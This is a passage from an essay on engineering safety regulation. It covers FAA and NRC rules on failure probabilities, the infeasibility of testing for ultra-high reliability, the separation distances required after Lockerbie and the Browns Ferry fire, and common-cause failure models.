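The exception is in paragraph (c), where the FAA states that the primary failure of certain single elements "cannot be sensibly estimated in numerical terms". If such a failure would probably have a hazardous effect, the manufacturer may rely on three other sections of the engine rules, which cover materials, the strength of rotors at excessive speed, and parts that operators must retire after a fixed life. The manufacturer must also list each such case in its analysis. It therefore doesn't need to estimate the part's probability of failure, but it has specific duties in making, testing and replacing the part. The FAA's *§ 33.75 Safety analysis* had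 the same wording in the 2024 edition of the regulations.

When the FAA rewrote its rules for aircraft systems in August 2024, the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney asked it to extend this exception to the installation of engines in aircraft. The FAA refused because the engine analysis does not consider how a failure affects a particular aircraft. It exempted only three kinds of engine and propeller failure from the probability scheme in 25.1309(b): a rupture or burn-through of the engine case, an uncontained rotor failure, and the release of debris from a propeller. The FAA said it exempted these failures because other rules already cover them, and did not say that their probabilities are impossible to estimate.

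A flight control jam occurs when an obstruction fixes a control surface, such as the rudder, or one of the pilot's controls in position. The FAA exempted these jams from 25.1309(b) because an applicant would have to determine numerical probabilities, which it called "not practical for flight control jams". The FAA's reasoning is plausible, since a loose tool or a lump of ice can jam a control, and the chance of either depends heavily on how people maintain and operate the aircraft.

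Another rule, 14 CFR 25.671(c)(3), requires the designer to assume that a control jams at any position it normally reaches, in almost any phase of flight, and to show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. The rule sets a probability limit only for additional failures. With the jam present, those that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

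The exception to "almost any phase" is the moment just before touchdown, when there may be no practical way to show that the aircraft would survive a jam. The FAA first proposed to let applicants ignore a jam then if they could show it was extremely improbable. The final rule dropped that test and instead requires applicants to minimise the risk "to the extent practical". Airbus wanted a similar exception for take-off, where the exposure is also short, but the FAA replied that practical designs can deal with jams then. De Havilland asked whether it could still use probabilities for jams in one type of mechanism during take-off. The FAA answered that neither the probability of a jam nor the short exposure counts under this rule.

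The European regulator, EASA, exempts jams from the single-failure ban but not from the rest of its equivalent of 25.1309(b). Whether a probability is practical to estimate is therefore partly a matter of opinion, even between two regulators trying to make their rules match.

### How long a test would have to run

For some hazards it is possible to calculate how much evidence a number would need. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

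P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

When a system has run for n hours without a failure, engineers usually calculate a 95% upper bound on its failure rate λ by finding the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. To show at this confidence level that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure.

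| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

Accepting 50% confidence instead of 95% doesn't help much, because the target in the last row would still require about 690 million hours of testing. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound from 3.0/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the design stays the same throughout.

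A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would log 90 million hours in 30 years. Even if a certain catastrophe never happened in that time, the bound would be one in 30 million, more than thirty times the guidance figure. A fleet could therefore complete its whole life without the catastrophe even if the system fell far short of the target.

Engineers avoid this problem for hardware by combining parts, as in the earlier example of two valves that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate for one valve takes only 300,000 hours of testing. Engineers can then calculate the chance of both failing without observing it, but only if the valves fail independently. This method cannot be used for a part that has no backup.

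The FAA does not accept that a single failure can be extremely improbable. In the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable from assessments of how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. The FAA declined, citing its long-standing position and its judgement that the change would reduce safety. A good reason for this position is that demonstrating such a rate for one part by testing alone would take three billion hours.

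### Software

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to programs that control aircraft and other dangerous machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

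Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts, such as extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of these, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need to reach about three failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

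Testing faster than real time can help mainly with systems that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month in normal use, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testers can finish in 16 days. At that rate, they can't test a flight-control program faster than real time, because it already receives about ten inputs a second.

The most promising shortcut copies the approach used for hardware. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

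Testing cannot confirm that the versions fail independently, because the joint failures that would disprove it are too rare to observe. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true joint rate were one in ten million hours, the system would fail a thousand times more often than predicted, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up on showing by experiment that it is met, and they found neither option appealing.

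Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they judged that for some applications the combined evidence would still fall short of what was needed, often by several orders of magnitude. They saw three honest responses: to use the software with limited confidence that it is safe enough, not to use it, or to set an easier requirement and defend it publicly as an acceptable risk.

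The aviation industry mostly took a different approach. Its software standard, DO-178, calls for stricter development practices where a failure would be more serious. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to the explanation quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about this approach. In their paraphrase, which they admit some people called a caricature, the industry requires a very low failure probability, accepts that nobody can prove it, and then certifies the software by some other, insufficient method.

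In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap, fast computers allow far more simulated testing than in 1993. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers' way of recognising a wrong answer is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being credited with a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 occasions of use, because the limit depends on the system. A reactor's protection program may be only a few lines long, whereas air traffic control involves a huge network of software. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed to fail no more than once in ten million occasions of use, and the figure for a newer proposed reactor was one in a billion.

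Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can set an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but not one low enough for aircraft electronics. The dispute is therefore over whether to keep using probabilities, since there is little disagreement about how weak the test evidence is.

### Whether every uncertainty has a number

The main objection to rules without numbers is that a probability doesn't have to come from a test. It can simply express how confident someone is, as a bookmaker's odds do. The argument goes like this:

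1. Anyone who is unsure whether a failure will happen can express that doubt as a probability, even with no data.
2. Nobody can protect a machine against everything imaginable, so a regulator who requires one precaution and not another must have some view of how likely the hazards are.
3. A regulator who refuses to give a number is therefore still using one, without disclosing it.
4. Other people can criticise a stated judgement more easily than a hidden one.
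5. So the regulator should state the number.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty, including doubts about the evidence and assumptions in a safety case. They point out that even opponents of using probabilities disagree about which development practices give better assurance, and that this is really a disagreement about how often accidents will happen. They regard it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that engineers have little reason for confidence.

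The second premise is clearly right, as the aviation rules show. The FAA judges likelihood when it lets a designer leave out a failure that any experienced person would rule out, and when it ignores combinations of a single failure with extremely remote weather. But the third premise is too strong. To require protection against a jammed rudder, a regulator needs to believe that jams are likely enough to be worth the cost of the protection. That belief is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, and the regulator may have no reason to pick one.

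The usual reply to the objection is that a number nobody can check cannot be used to test compliance. Suppose two engineers agree that a program either is perfect or has a fault that causes a catastrophe once in a million hours. One is 99.9% sure that it's perfect, so the expected rate of catastrophe is 0.001 × one in a million, or one in a billion per hour, which meets the target. The other is 99% sure, which gives one in 100 million and misses the target by a factor of ten. If they then test the program for 10,000 hours and see no failures, each engineer's estimate should fall by only about 1%, so they will still disagree.

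The verdict depends on whether the engineer's initial doubt was one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and the test can't show which was right. Someone who starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible gets the same bound of 3.0/n as before. To claim a lower rate from the same test, a person needs some other source of confidence. If the first engineer works for the manufacturer, the regulator cannot show that the engineer's estimate is wrong. Estimates of the risk from AI have the same weakness.

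This reply is a sound argument against using such a number as a pass mark, but it does not justify a regulator keeping its own estimate private. Rough probabilities help a regulator decide which precautions to require, and publishing its reasoning, with an uncertainty range, lets others challenge it. The regulator can then judge the manufacturer on something an inspector can check, such as whether the aircraft still flies with its rudder jammed.

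Refusing to use probabilities also has drawbacks that the reply doesn't address. In the 2024 rulemaking, the FAA required designers to consider certain combinations of failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, regardless of probability when the flight controls help keep the structure from vibrating dangerously. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association argued that continuing to exclude extremely improbable combinations would encourage more reliable designs. This is a fair point because the rule gives designers no credit for making such a combination rarer, although airlines still have commercial reasons to want reliable hydraulics.

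Littlewood and Strigini raise a more serious problem. When a standard asks only whether the developer followed recommended practices, people have little incentive to find out whether those practices work. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, still couldn't agree on how dependable a system is when its developers have followed the recommended practices. A precautionary rule needs some check on its effectiveness, such as a record of failures in service and how well the precautions worked in each case.

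### Thrust reversers

Choosing between requiring a precaution and setting a risk target is hardest when the precaution may be impossible. A thrust reverser slows an aircraft after landing by redirecting air from the jet engine forwards. If one opens in flight, it can make the aircraft uncontrollable. This happened in 1991 to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

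A task force whose report is available from the FAA (2022) counted about 200 in-flight deployments of thrust reversers on large aircraft and four accidents that it believed were related to them. It attributed two of the accidents to pilots' mistakes and one to an airline's dispatching an aircraft whose instruments indicated that the reversers were unlocked. It also admitted that the FAA might not have fully considered how a deployment would affect control when certifying earlier aircraft, and that manufacturers had not designed some reversers as critical systems.

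Until 2024, under the written rule, 14 CFR 25.933(a)(1), manufacturers had to assume that a thrust reverser would open in flight and show that the aircraft would remain controllable. Showing this has become harder because most large airliners now have two very powerful engines, so a reverser opening on one of them has a greater effect. AIN's *FAA Advisory Circular Addresses Unwanted Reverse Thrust* (2024) quotes the FAA's acknowledgement that recovery has become less likely on these aircraft.

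Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers can still show that the aircraft stays controllable, or they can use what the FAA calls the reliability option. Under this option, they assume that a deployment would be catastrophic and show that the reverser complies with 25.1309(b). The FAA had already accepted this approach for many aircraft as an equivalent level of safety, so the change mostly brought the rule into line with practice.

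One commenter, Air Tech Consulting, wanted to keep the old rule and cited three in-flight deployments in the previous twelve months. The FAA replied that none was a real deployment, because each was either a false warning or a failure of the main lock in which a second lock caught the reverser door after it moved slightly. On 21 June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a reverser did open in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The FAA noted that the manufacturer had not certified that aircraft under the reliability approach. A later review had accepted it based on evidence that it could be controlled in some flight conditions and a reliability analysis for the rest.

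The reliability option still requires some precaution. Because 25.1309(b) also bans catastrophic single failures, a manufacturer can't rely on one lock, however low its failure rate. Locks are also much easier to assess than software, because engineers can test each one separately and, if the locks are independent, multiply the results, as with the two valves. A rotor burst could damage several locks at once, and the FAA's guidance for the new rule, *AC 25.933-1*, has separate sections on rotor bursts and on protecting the devices that hold the reverser closed.

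Air Tech's evidence was weak, since in at least some of its incidents a second lock worked. But the FAA's answer leaves some doubt. At least three of the four accidents in the task force's count involved human mistakes, which an analysis based on failure rates for locks could easily leave out. The agency also cited the many designs it had approved under the reliability approach, but a good record for those designs couldn't confirm a rate of one in a billion without three billion hours of flying.

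Allowing the reliability option is reasonable where no practical design would keep the aircraft controllable, because the alternative might be to fly without reversers, which help aircraft to stop. The 2024 rule is weak because it lets a manufacturer choose this option even where it could have kept the aircraft controllable. The engine specialists whose concerns led the FAA to rewrite its engine-installation rule in 1977 had warned against this use of a low probability. A better rule would require the aircraft to be controllable in every flight condition where that is practicable and accept a reliability analysis only for the rest, as in the review of the MD-11. The FAA's guidance includes such a mixed option, but the rule does not require it.

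## Separation and shielding

A regulator can require an aircraft designer to keep the copies of a vital system far enough apart that one explosion is unlikely to destroy them all, even though nobody can show how likely a bomb on board is. People can disagree about how far is enough, so the rule needs a distance that an inspector can measure. US regulators have set such distances for explosions in aircraft and for fires in nuclear power plants.

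### A sphere between the copies

On 21 December 1988, a bomb exploded in the forward hold of a Pan Am Boeing 747 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. An international pilots' association had already proposed aircraft design standards to protect against bombs and hijackers. Within months of the bombing, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, formed a group to write such standards, and the agency adopted them in 1997. The FAA put them into US law eleven years later (Federal Register, 2008).

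One part of that rule, 14 CFR 25.795(c)(2), covers systems that an aircraft needs in order to keep flying and land safely. If the aircraft has more than one copy of such a system, the manufacturer must separate the copies by at least the diameter of an imaginary sphere, "except where impracticable". The requirement applies to new types of aircraft with more than 60 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 100,000 pounds. The diameter in feet is

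D = 2√(H₀/π), where H₀ = P × Aₛ and P = Aₛ/6240 + 0.024

Aₛ is the largest cross-sectional area of the pressurised fuselage, in square feet. H₀ is the area of a hole, and D is the diameter of a round hole with that area. The FAA took the hole from an older rule, 14 CFR 25.365(e), under which manufacturers consider the effects of a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

A fuselage with a cross-section of 119 square feet is about 12.3 feet across if it is round. For this fuselage, P is 119/6240 + 0.024, or 0.043, and H₀ is 0.043 × 119, or 5.1 square feet. A round hole of that area is about 2.6 feet wide, so the copies must be at least that far apart.

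| Width of a round fuselage | Cross-section | Minimum gap | Gap as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 79 square feet | 1.9 feet | 19% |
| 12.3 feet | 119 square feet | 2.6 feet | 21% |
| 16 feet | 201 square feet | 3.8 feet | 24% |
| 20 feet | 314 square feet | 5.05 feet | 25% |

The required gap has a maximum of 5.05 feet, which a round fuselage reaches at about 19 feet across. Up to that width, the gap increases faster than the width of the aircraft. *Survivability of Systems* (2008), the FAA's non-binding guidance on the rule, explains that a system's size depends mostly on what it does, so a larger aircraft has proportionally more room to spread its systems out.

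Boeing asked how to measure the gap, since pipes and boxes have bulk and shape. The FAA answered that the sphere must be able to pass between any parts of the two systems. If it can, an event that destroys everything inside a sphere of that size will destroy at most one copy. Such an event could still destroy one copy each of several different systems, so the FAA also expects the manufacturer to check that the aircraft can fly on whatever is left.

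The sphere represents an assumed failure of a specified size, with no stated cause. Boeing and Bombardier pointed out that the FAA hadn't specified how powerful a bomb the aircraft should withstand. The FAA agreed, but said it wanted to improve an aircraft's chances regardless of the bomb's energy. Boeing also wanted the rule to state that its purpose was protection against explosive and incendiary devices, while Embraer wanted it to give them as just one example. The FAA kept the wording because it expected the separation to help against other events too.

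Boeing and an airline association asked for a formal risk analysis before the FAA went ahead, in case the rule duplicated other security measures. The FAA refused because the analysis tool they had in mind was still under development and the agency already had intelligence, some of it classified, that the threat was significant. Such intelligence is a reasonable basis for requiring a precaution, but outsiders can't check how much the precaution achieves. A 2.6-foot gap is presumably enough for some bombs and not for others, and the FAA treats the details as sensitive security information.

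### Where the sphere does not fit

Some parts of an aircraft have no room for the sphere. Many systems converge on the flight deck, the electronic equipment bays hold many systems in a small space, and the fuselage narrows towards the tail. The manufacturer must still achieve the best separation it can there. In an equipment bay, for example, it could put one copy of a system at the end furthest from the passengers and cargo, and the other as far from the first as practicable.

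The FAA does not apply the sphere to the wing roots or the tail surfaces, so that requirement would not have protected the hydraulic pipes that fragments cut in Flight 232's horizontal tail. Only the rule on rotor bursts covers that danger.

A manufacturer should rely on shielding only where separation is impracticable. It then needs to shield one copy of the system, the more capable one if they differ. The shield must stop an aluminium sphere half an inch across, travelling at 430 feet per second. A 0.09-inch plate of a common aircraft aluminium alloy is sufficient, as is any permanent part of the aircraft that gives the same protection. The system also needs flexible mountings, or an equivalent, so that it keeps working if the structure holding it shifts by about six inches.

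This test isn't very demanding. The sphere weighs about 3 grams and carries about 26 joules of energy, less than a tenth of the 300-joule impact that a cockpit door must withstand under the same regulation. Two groups representing airline crews, commenting on the same test for cargo fire equipment, argued that the sphere's speed should be closer to that of the blast. The FAA replied that the sphere represents nearby objects that the explosion breaks up and scatters. It said that fragments of the bomb casing, which may fly much faster, are not a hazard to the systems. The FAA kept most of the supporting evidence secret, so outsiders can't easily assess this either.

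In the FAA's tests, the blast pressure did not affect the systems, and the agency concluded that trying to block it would probably increase the damage. A likely reason is that a broad plate catches the pressure like a sail and transfers the load to whatever holds it. The FAA therefore recommends making a shield no larger than absolutely necessary, so that the pressure can pass around it.

Separation takes priority over shielding for the same reason as with rotor fragments. The blast tests add a second reason, because a shield that blocks the pressure can increase the damage.

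### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to check for air leaks. The flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around some electrical cables, and the fire spread quickly through the seal and along the cables, according to *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC, which licenses US reactors, had begun work only that January.

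The fire burned for seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The workers at first avoided water because the accepted advice was not to use it on electrical fires. Once they turned a single hose on the fire, they put it out within half an hour.

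The plant had backups for its safety systems, but the fire damaged the cables of both the systems and their backups. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of a second. The operators still shut both reactors down and kept them cool.

The 1971 regulation then in force was about as general as the rule on rotor bursts. It required plants to minimise the "probability and effect of fires and explosions", but came with no guidance on how. In practice, the NRC accepted a plant if it followed the standards of the National Fire Protection Association, a private safety body, and had an acceptable rating from a major fire insurer. These requirements were similar to those for fossil-fuel power stations, which have no reactor to keep cool after a fire.

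### Three ways to protect the cables

The NRC published guidance in 1976 and spent the next four years reviewing plants, often disagreeing with their owners about whether particular arrangements were good enough. In November 1980 it settled the disputed points with detailed rules in Appendix R to 10 CFR Part 50. Appendix R applies to plants that were operating before 1979, and the NRC put similar conditions into the licences of newer ones.

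The rules are about "trains", which are sets of equipment that can each do the same job alone. After a fire, one of the trains needed to shut down the reactor must be free of fire damage. If two trains are in the same area, the owner can choose one of three protections:

- a fire barrier between them that lasts three hours in a laboratory test
- more than 20 feet of horizontal space between them with nothing in it that could burn, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system such as sprinklers
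- a one-hour barrier around one of the trains, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

If none of these will work, the plant needs another way to shut down that doesn't depend on anything in that area.

An inspector can check these protections by measuring distances, reading a test certificate and looking at the ceiling. Many plant owners wanted the NRC to require only that shutdown equipment be protected, and to leave the details to another document. The NRC (1980) refused because the general wording had caused the disputes.

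The NRC also explained that it had not specified a fire for plants to withstand because nobody could predict how a fire would start and spread. It specified the protections instead. The FAA does the reverse for rotor bursts, describing the fragments in its guidance and letting the manufacturer decide on the layout. The NRC's *Deterministic Fire Protection*, a later summary, describes the requirements as based on "an assumed serious fire", but the only figures a designer gets for that fire are those implied by the barrier ratings.

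Likelihood did affect the choice of protections. Inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, 20 feet of clear space is enough without detectors or sprinklers. The NRC accepted less protection there because people are less likely to bring in something that burns while the reactor is running. These requirements don't apply if the owner fills the containment with inert gas.

### Testing the 20 feet

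The NRC asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, to find out whether 20 feet was enough. Cline, von Riesemann and Chavez (1983), in *Investigation of Twenty-Foot Separation Distance as a Fire Protection Method*, report six full-scale fires in a room 25 feet long, 14 feet wide and 10 feet high. At one end they burned five gallons of heptane, a liquid fuel, under two vertical trays of cables. The cables they wanted to protect were 20 feet away, in trays one and two feet below the ceiling.

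Tests compared ordinary cable with cable that had passed an industry test for nuclear plants. Each was tried bare, with a fire-retardant coating, and with a ceramic blanket and steel covers. The ordinary cable short-circuited in all three arrangements, while the approved cable did so only when bare. In separate hour-long oven tests, the ordinary cable failed at 130°C and the approved cable at 250°C.

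Cline and colleagues concluded that 20 feet of separation was not adequate by itself in all the situations they tested. Hot gas from a fire rises and spreads under the ceiling, so in a small room it can heat a cable that the flames never reach.

Outside the containment, the 20-foot option also requires automatic suppression, so this result doesn't show that the option as a whole fails. The researchers installed three sprinkler heads only to record when they would have opened, so the experiment in effect showed what could happen if the sprinklers failed. The result is more worrying for the containment, where a plant may rely on distance alone. But a containment is usually far larger than the test room, and the researchers warned against extrapolating because nobody could yet calculate the effects of ceiling height, ventilation and type of fuel.

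The NRC kept the 20-foot distance. CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix R to Part 50*, checked in August 2026, still includes that option with fire suppression and, inside the containment, without it.

### Exemptions and the risk-informed alternative

Many of the older plants were hard to rearrange. By 1986, according to the NRC, some had barely begun the main modifications, and owners were asking for extensions to 1990 or beyond. Others asked for exemptions, which the NRC could grant if the plant would be about as safe without the required protection. It had granted more than 900 by 2001.

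Many exemptions let workers take action by hand instead of relying on protected cables, such as by stopping a pump that a fire had switched on. One site relied on 584 of these manual actions, covered by 15 exemptions. At another, workers would have had to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes of a fire.

Plant owners had protected many cables with a fire wrap called Thermo-Lag, which then failed endurance tests. As a result, most plants that used manual actions began doing so in the mid-1990s. In 2008 the NRC's inspector general found that nobody had carried out the tests needed to approve another key wrap as a one-hour or three-hour barrier. Inspectors can verify a distance more easily than a fire rating, because they can't see how long a wrap will last.

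GAO's *Fire Protection* (2000) reports that the NRC used risk assessments at 13 plants to examine the combined effect of exemptions and generally found it insignificant. But each exemption replaces a simple check with an argument about one plant. By 2008 the NRC had no central database of exemptions, and one of its commissioners described the result as a "patchwork of requirements".

Since 2004, plants have been able to use a different standard, the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 805. The owner models possible fires and estimates how likely each is to prevent a safe shutdown, then concentrates protection where the risk is highest. The NRC calls this "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because decisions rely on engineering analysis and operating experience as well as the estimates. By May 2008, the owners of 46 of the country's 104 reactors had announced that they would switch.

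The new standard lets owners spend money on the rooms that matter most and should reduce the need for exemptions, but it depends on scarce data. US plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and according to the NRC none threatened a safe shutdown. With 104 reactors, that is about 1,350 reactor-years without such a fire. The 3.0/n formula used earlier for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 450 reactor-years. Analysts can support a lower figure by estimating the steps separately, such as how often fires start and how often sprinklers fail, but that figure then depends on their models.

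Some critics find those models too cautious, and others find them not cautious enough. Some plant owners told the GAO that the guidance assumed worst-case fires and could make them spend millions of dollars for little extra safety. *40th anniversary of Browns Ferry fire*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, objects that the models dismiss a fire lasting as long as the 1975 one as too unlikely to worry about.

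The risk-informed standard is easiest to defend in an old building that has no room for 20 feet of clear space, where the alternative may be an exemption that relies on a worker reaching a valve quickly. In a new plant, the designer can put the trains in separate rooms from the start, so there is much less reason to accept a low risk estimate instead of a wall.

### Are the distances arbitrary?

Critics can fairly call these distances arbitrary. The FAA based its sphere on a hole in the fuselage, not on published measurements of what a bomb destroys. The NRC based its fire rules on what insurers expected of well-protected factories. An early draft gave credit for a separation of 50 feet, but the final version dropped it. Utilities later challenged Appendix R in court, arguing among other things that the NRC had not justified it technically, according to a case summary by StudyBuddy Pro. There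 is also no sharp difference in safety between 19 feet and 21 feet.

Precise wording can also forbid harmless designs. The draft of Appendix R required plants to use fresh water for fighting fires and to have an underground water main. Plant owners pointed out that salty water also puts out fires, and that some of the pipes had to come above ground to enter buildings. The NRC removed both requirements.

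A related complaint is that such rules protect only against the last accident. Appendix R followed a cable fire, and the sphere followed a bomb in a hold. In 2001, industry tests showed that a fire could cause several pieces of equipment to start or malfunction on their own at nearly the same time. Appendix R mentions the short circuits that cause this, but plants had generally planned for one malfunction at a time.

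Defenders of fixed distances have two good arguments. People can check the distances, and a plant built to an imperfect distance is safer than one left unchanged while people argue over the right one. The alternative in 1980 was to return to the general wording, under which the NRC and the plant owners had argued for years while the cables stayed where they were.

Second, a gap between two trains helps regardless of what started the damage. Of the 125 fires reported from 1995 to 2007, 41% were electrical, 14% came from maintenance work and 7% involved oil. A rule against candles would not have prevented most of these fires.

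The Sandia fires illustrate a limit to this second answer. The protection a gap gives doesn't depend on what caused the damage, but it does depend on how the damage spreads. Two and a half feet may be plenty against scattered debris but almost useless against a long fire, and 20 feet may be plenty in a large hall but too little under a low ceiling. Distance also doesn't protect against a failure that reaches both copies without crossing the space between them, such as a design fault they share.

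A fixed distance is a sound rule when the damage stays local and someone has tested how far it spreads. The NRC was right to order its tests, although testing before it chose the distance would have been better. Where heat or smoke can travel, the rule should add a second protection, as Appendix R does outside the containment. The FAA's sphere is the most open to the charge of being arbitrary, because the agency has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge the sphere's size.

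### Space, weight and access

The most obvious drawback of separation is the space it takes up. Small aircraft have little space, which is one reason the FAA's formula allows smaller gaps in them. In a nuclear plant, the 20 feet must also stay free of anything that burns, so the owner loses the use of that floor space for as long as the plant runs.

Precautions against different hazards can also conflict. For example, a designer who moves both copies of a pipe away from the wheels to protect them from a bursting tyre may put them too close together to meet the sphere rule. Boeing and Airbus raised this problem, and the FAA replied that it could not think of a case where a design could not meet both rules. If one arises, the designer may treat the sphere as impracticable and protect the systems in some other way.

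Separate routes usually require longer pipes and cables, which add weight and increase fuel use. The FAA estimated that its whole 2008 security rule, including cockpit protection and other measures, would cost $1.4 billion up to 2061 and bring benefits of $2.7 billion. For smaller airliners, the extra fuel and other costs came to about $2,600 per aircraft a year. These figures are for new designs. The FAA did not apply the sphere requirement to existing types because changing them would have cost more than the benefits were worth, so airlines can keep flying aircraft that don't comply.

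The effect on access is harder to price. Mechanics have to visit two places instead of one, and can't inspect a wrapped cable without removing the wrap. In an emergency, workers may have to cross the plant to reach equipment in different rooms. The NRC therefore requires emergency lights with eight-hour batteries along the routes to any equipment needed for a safe shutdown. It rejected requests for two-hour batteries because eight-hour ones cost only slightly more.

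## Duplication and failures with a common cause

Keeping two copies of a system apart doesn't help if both contain the same mistake or depend on the same supply. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. Such failures are the main reason two copies are rarely as safe as one would calculate by multiplying their failure probabilities.

A mundane event can disable every copy of a component. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, describe an airliner whose four generator control devices sat close together in the belly of the aircraft. A galley sink above them overflowed and ruined all four. Similarly, debris from one engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of United 232. A designer can prevent both accidents by moving the copies apart, but that doesn't work for every shared cause. McCormick and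 colleagues point out that contaminated fuel can stop all of an aircraft's engines, however many it has.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with a single number, β (beta). Suppose each of two copies, or "channels", fails with probability p when needed, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The two channels can then fail together in two ways. Either a shared cause occurs, with probability βp, or each channel fails for its own separate reasons, with probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding these gives

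P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p = 0.001, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures have a common cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. If the channels failed independently, it would be 0.001², or 1 in a million. The pair is therefore about ten times less likely to fail than a single channel, but about a hundred times more likely to fail than if the channels were independent.

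The next table uses the same p and assumes that a shared cause disables every copy.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that two copies fail | Chance that three copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Once β, the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause, reaches 1%, a third copy adds almost nothing. Better components also help less than they would if the channels failed independently. At a β of 10%, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, rather than a hundred times, so the designer would do better to reduce β.

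β is difficult to determine. Engineers estimate it from the records of similar equipment, or by judging how much the copies have in common. For very reliable parts, even a small β is hard to rule out. In the earlier software example, a β of only 1% would make joint failures a thousand times more common than independence predicts, and testing could fail to reveal this.

### Why separately written programs fail together

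For programming mistakes in identical copies of a program, β is 1, so the second copy adds no protection. The voting scheme described earlier, called N-version programming, is an attempt to solve this problem by having separate teams write their own versions from one specification.

NASA's Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programmers who never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would give a wrong answer for input x. If a customer picks two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system receives in use gives

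P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability also includes the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So on average, two versions from the same population of programmers fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and nearly always more often.

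Suppose that every programmer handles 99% of inputs correctly, and that a tenth of programmers get the remaining 1% wrong. The average program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 1 in a million. These figures are the same as in the beta-factor example, although no programmer copied another's work.

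Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programmers, so they assumed plausible distributions of difficulty. In one, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. A vote among five versions then reduces failures by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the factor would be more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. To get below one failure in a billion, a customer would need seventeen versions instead of five.

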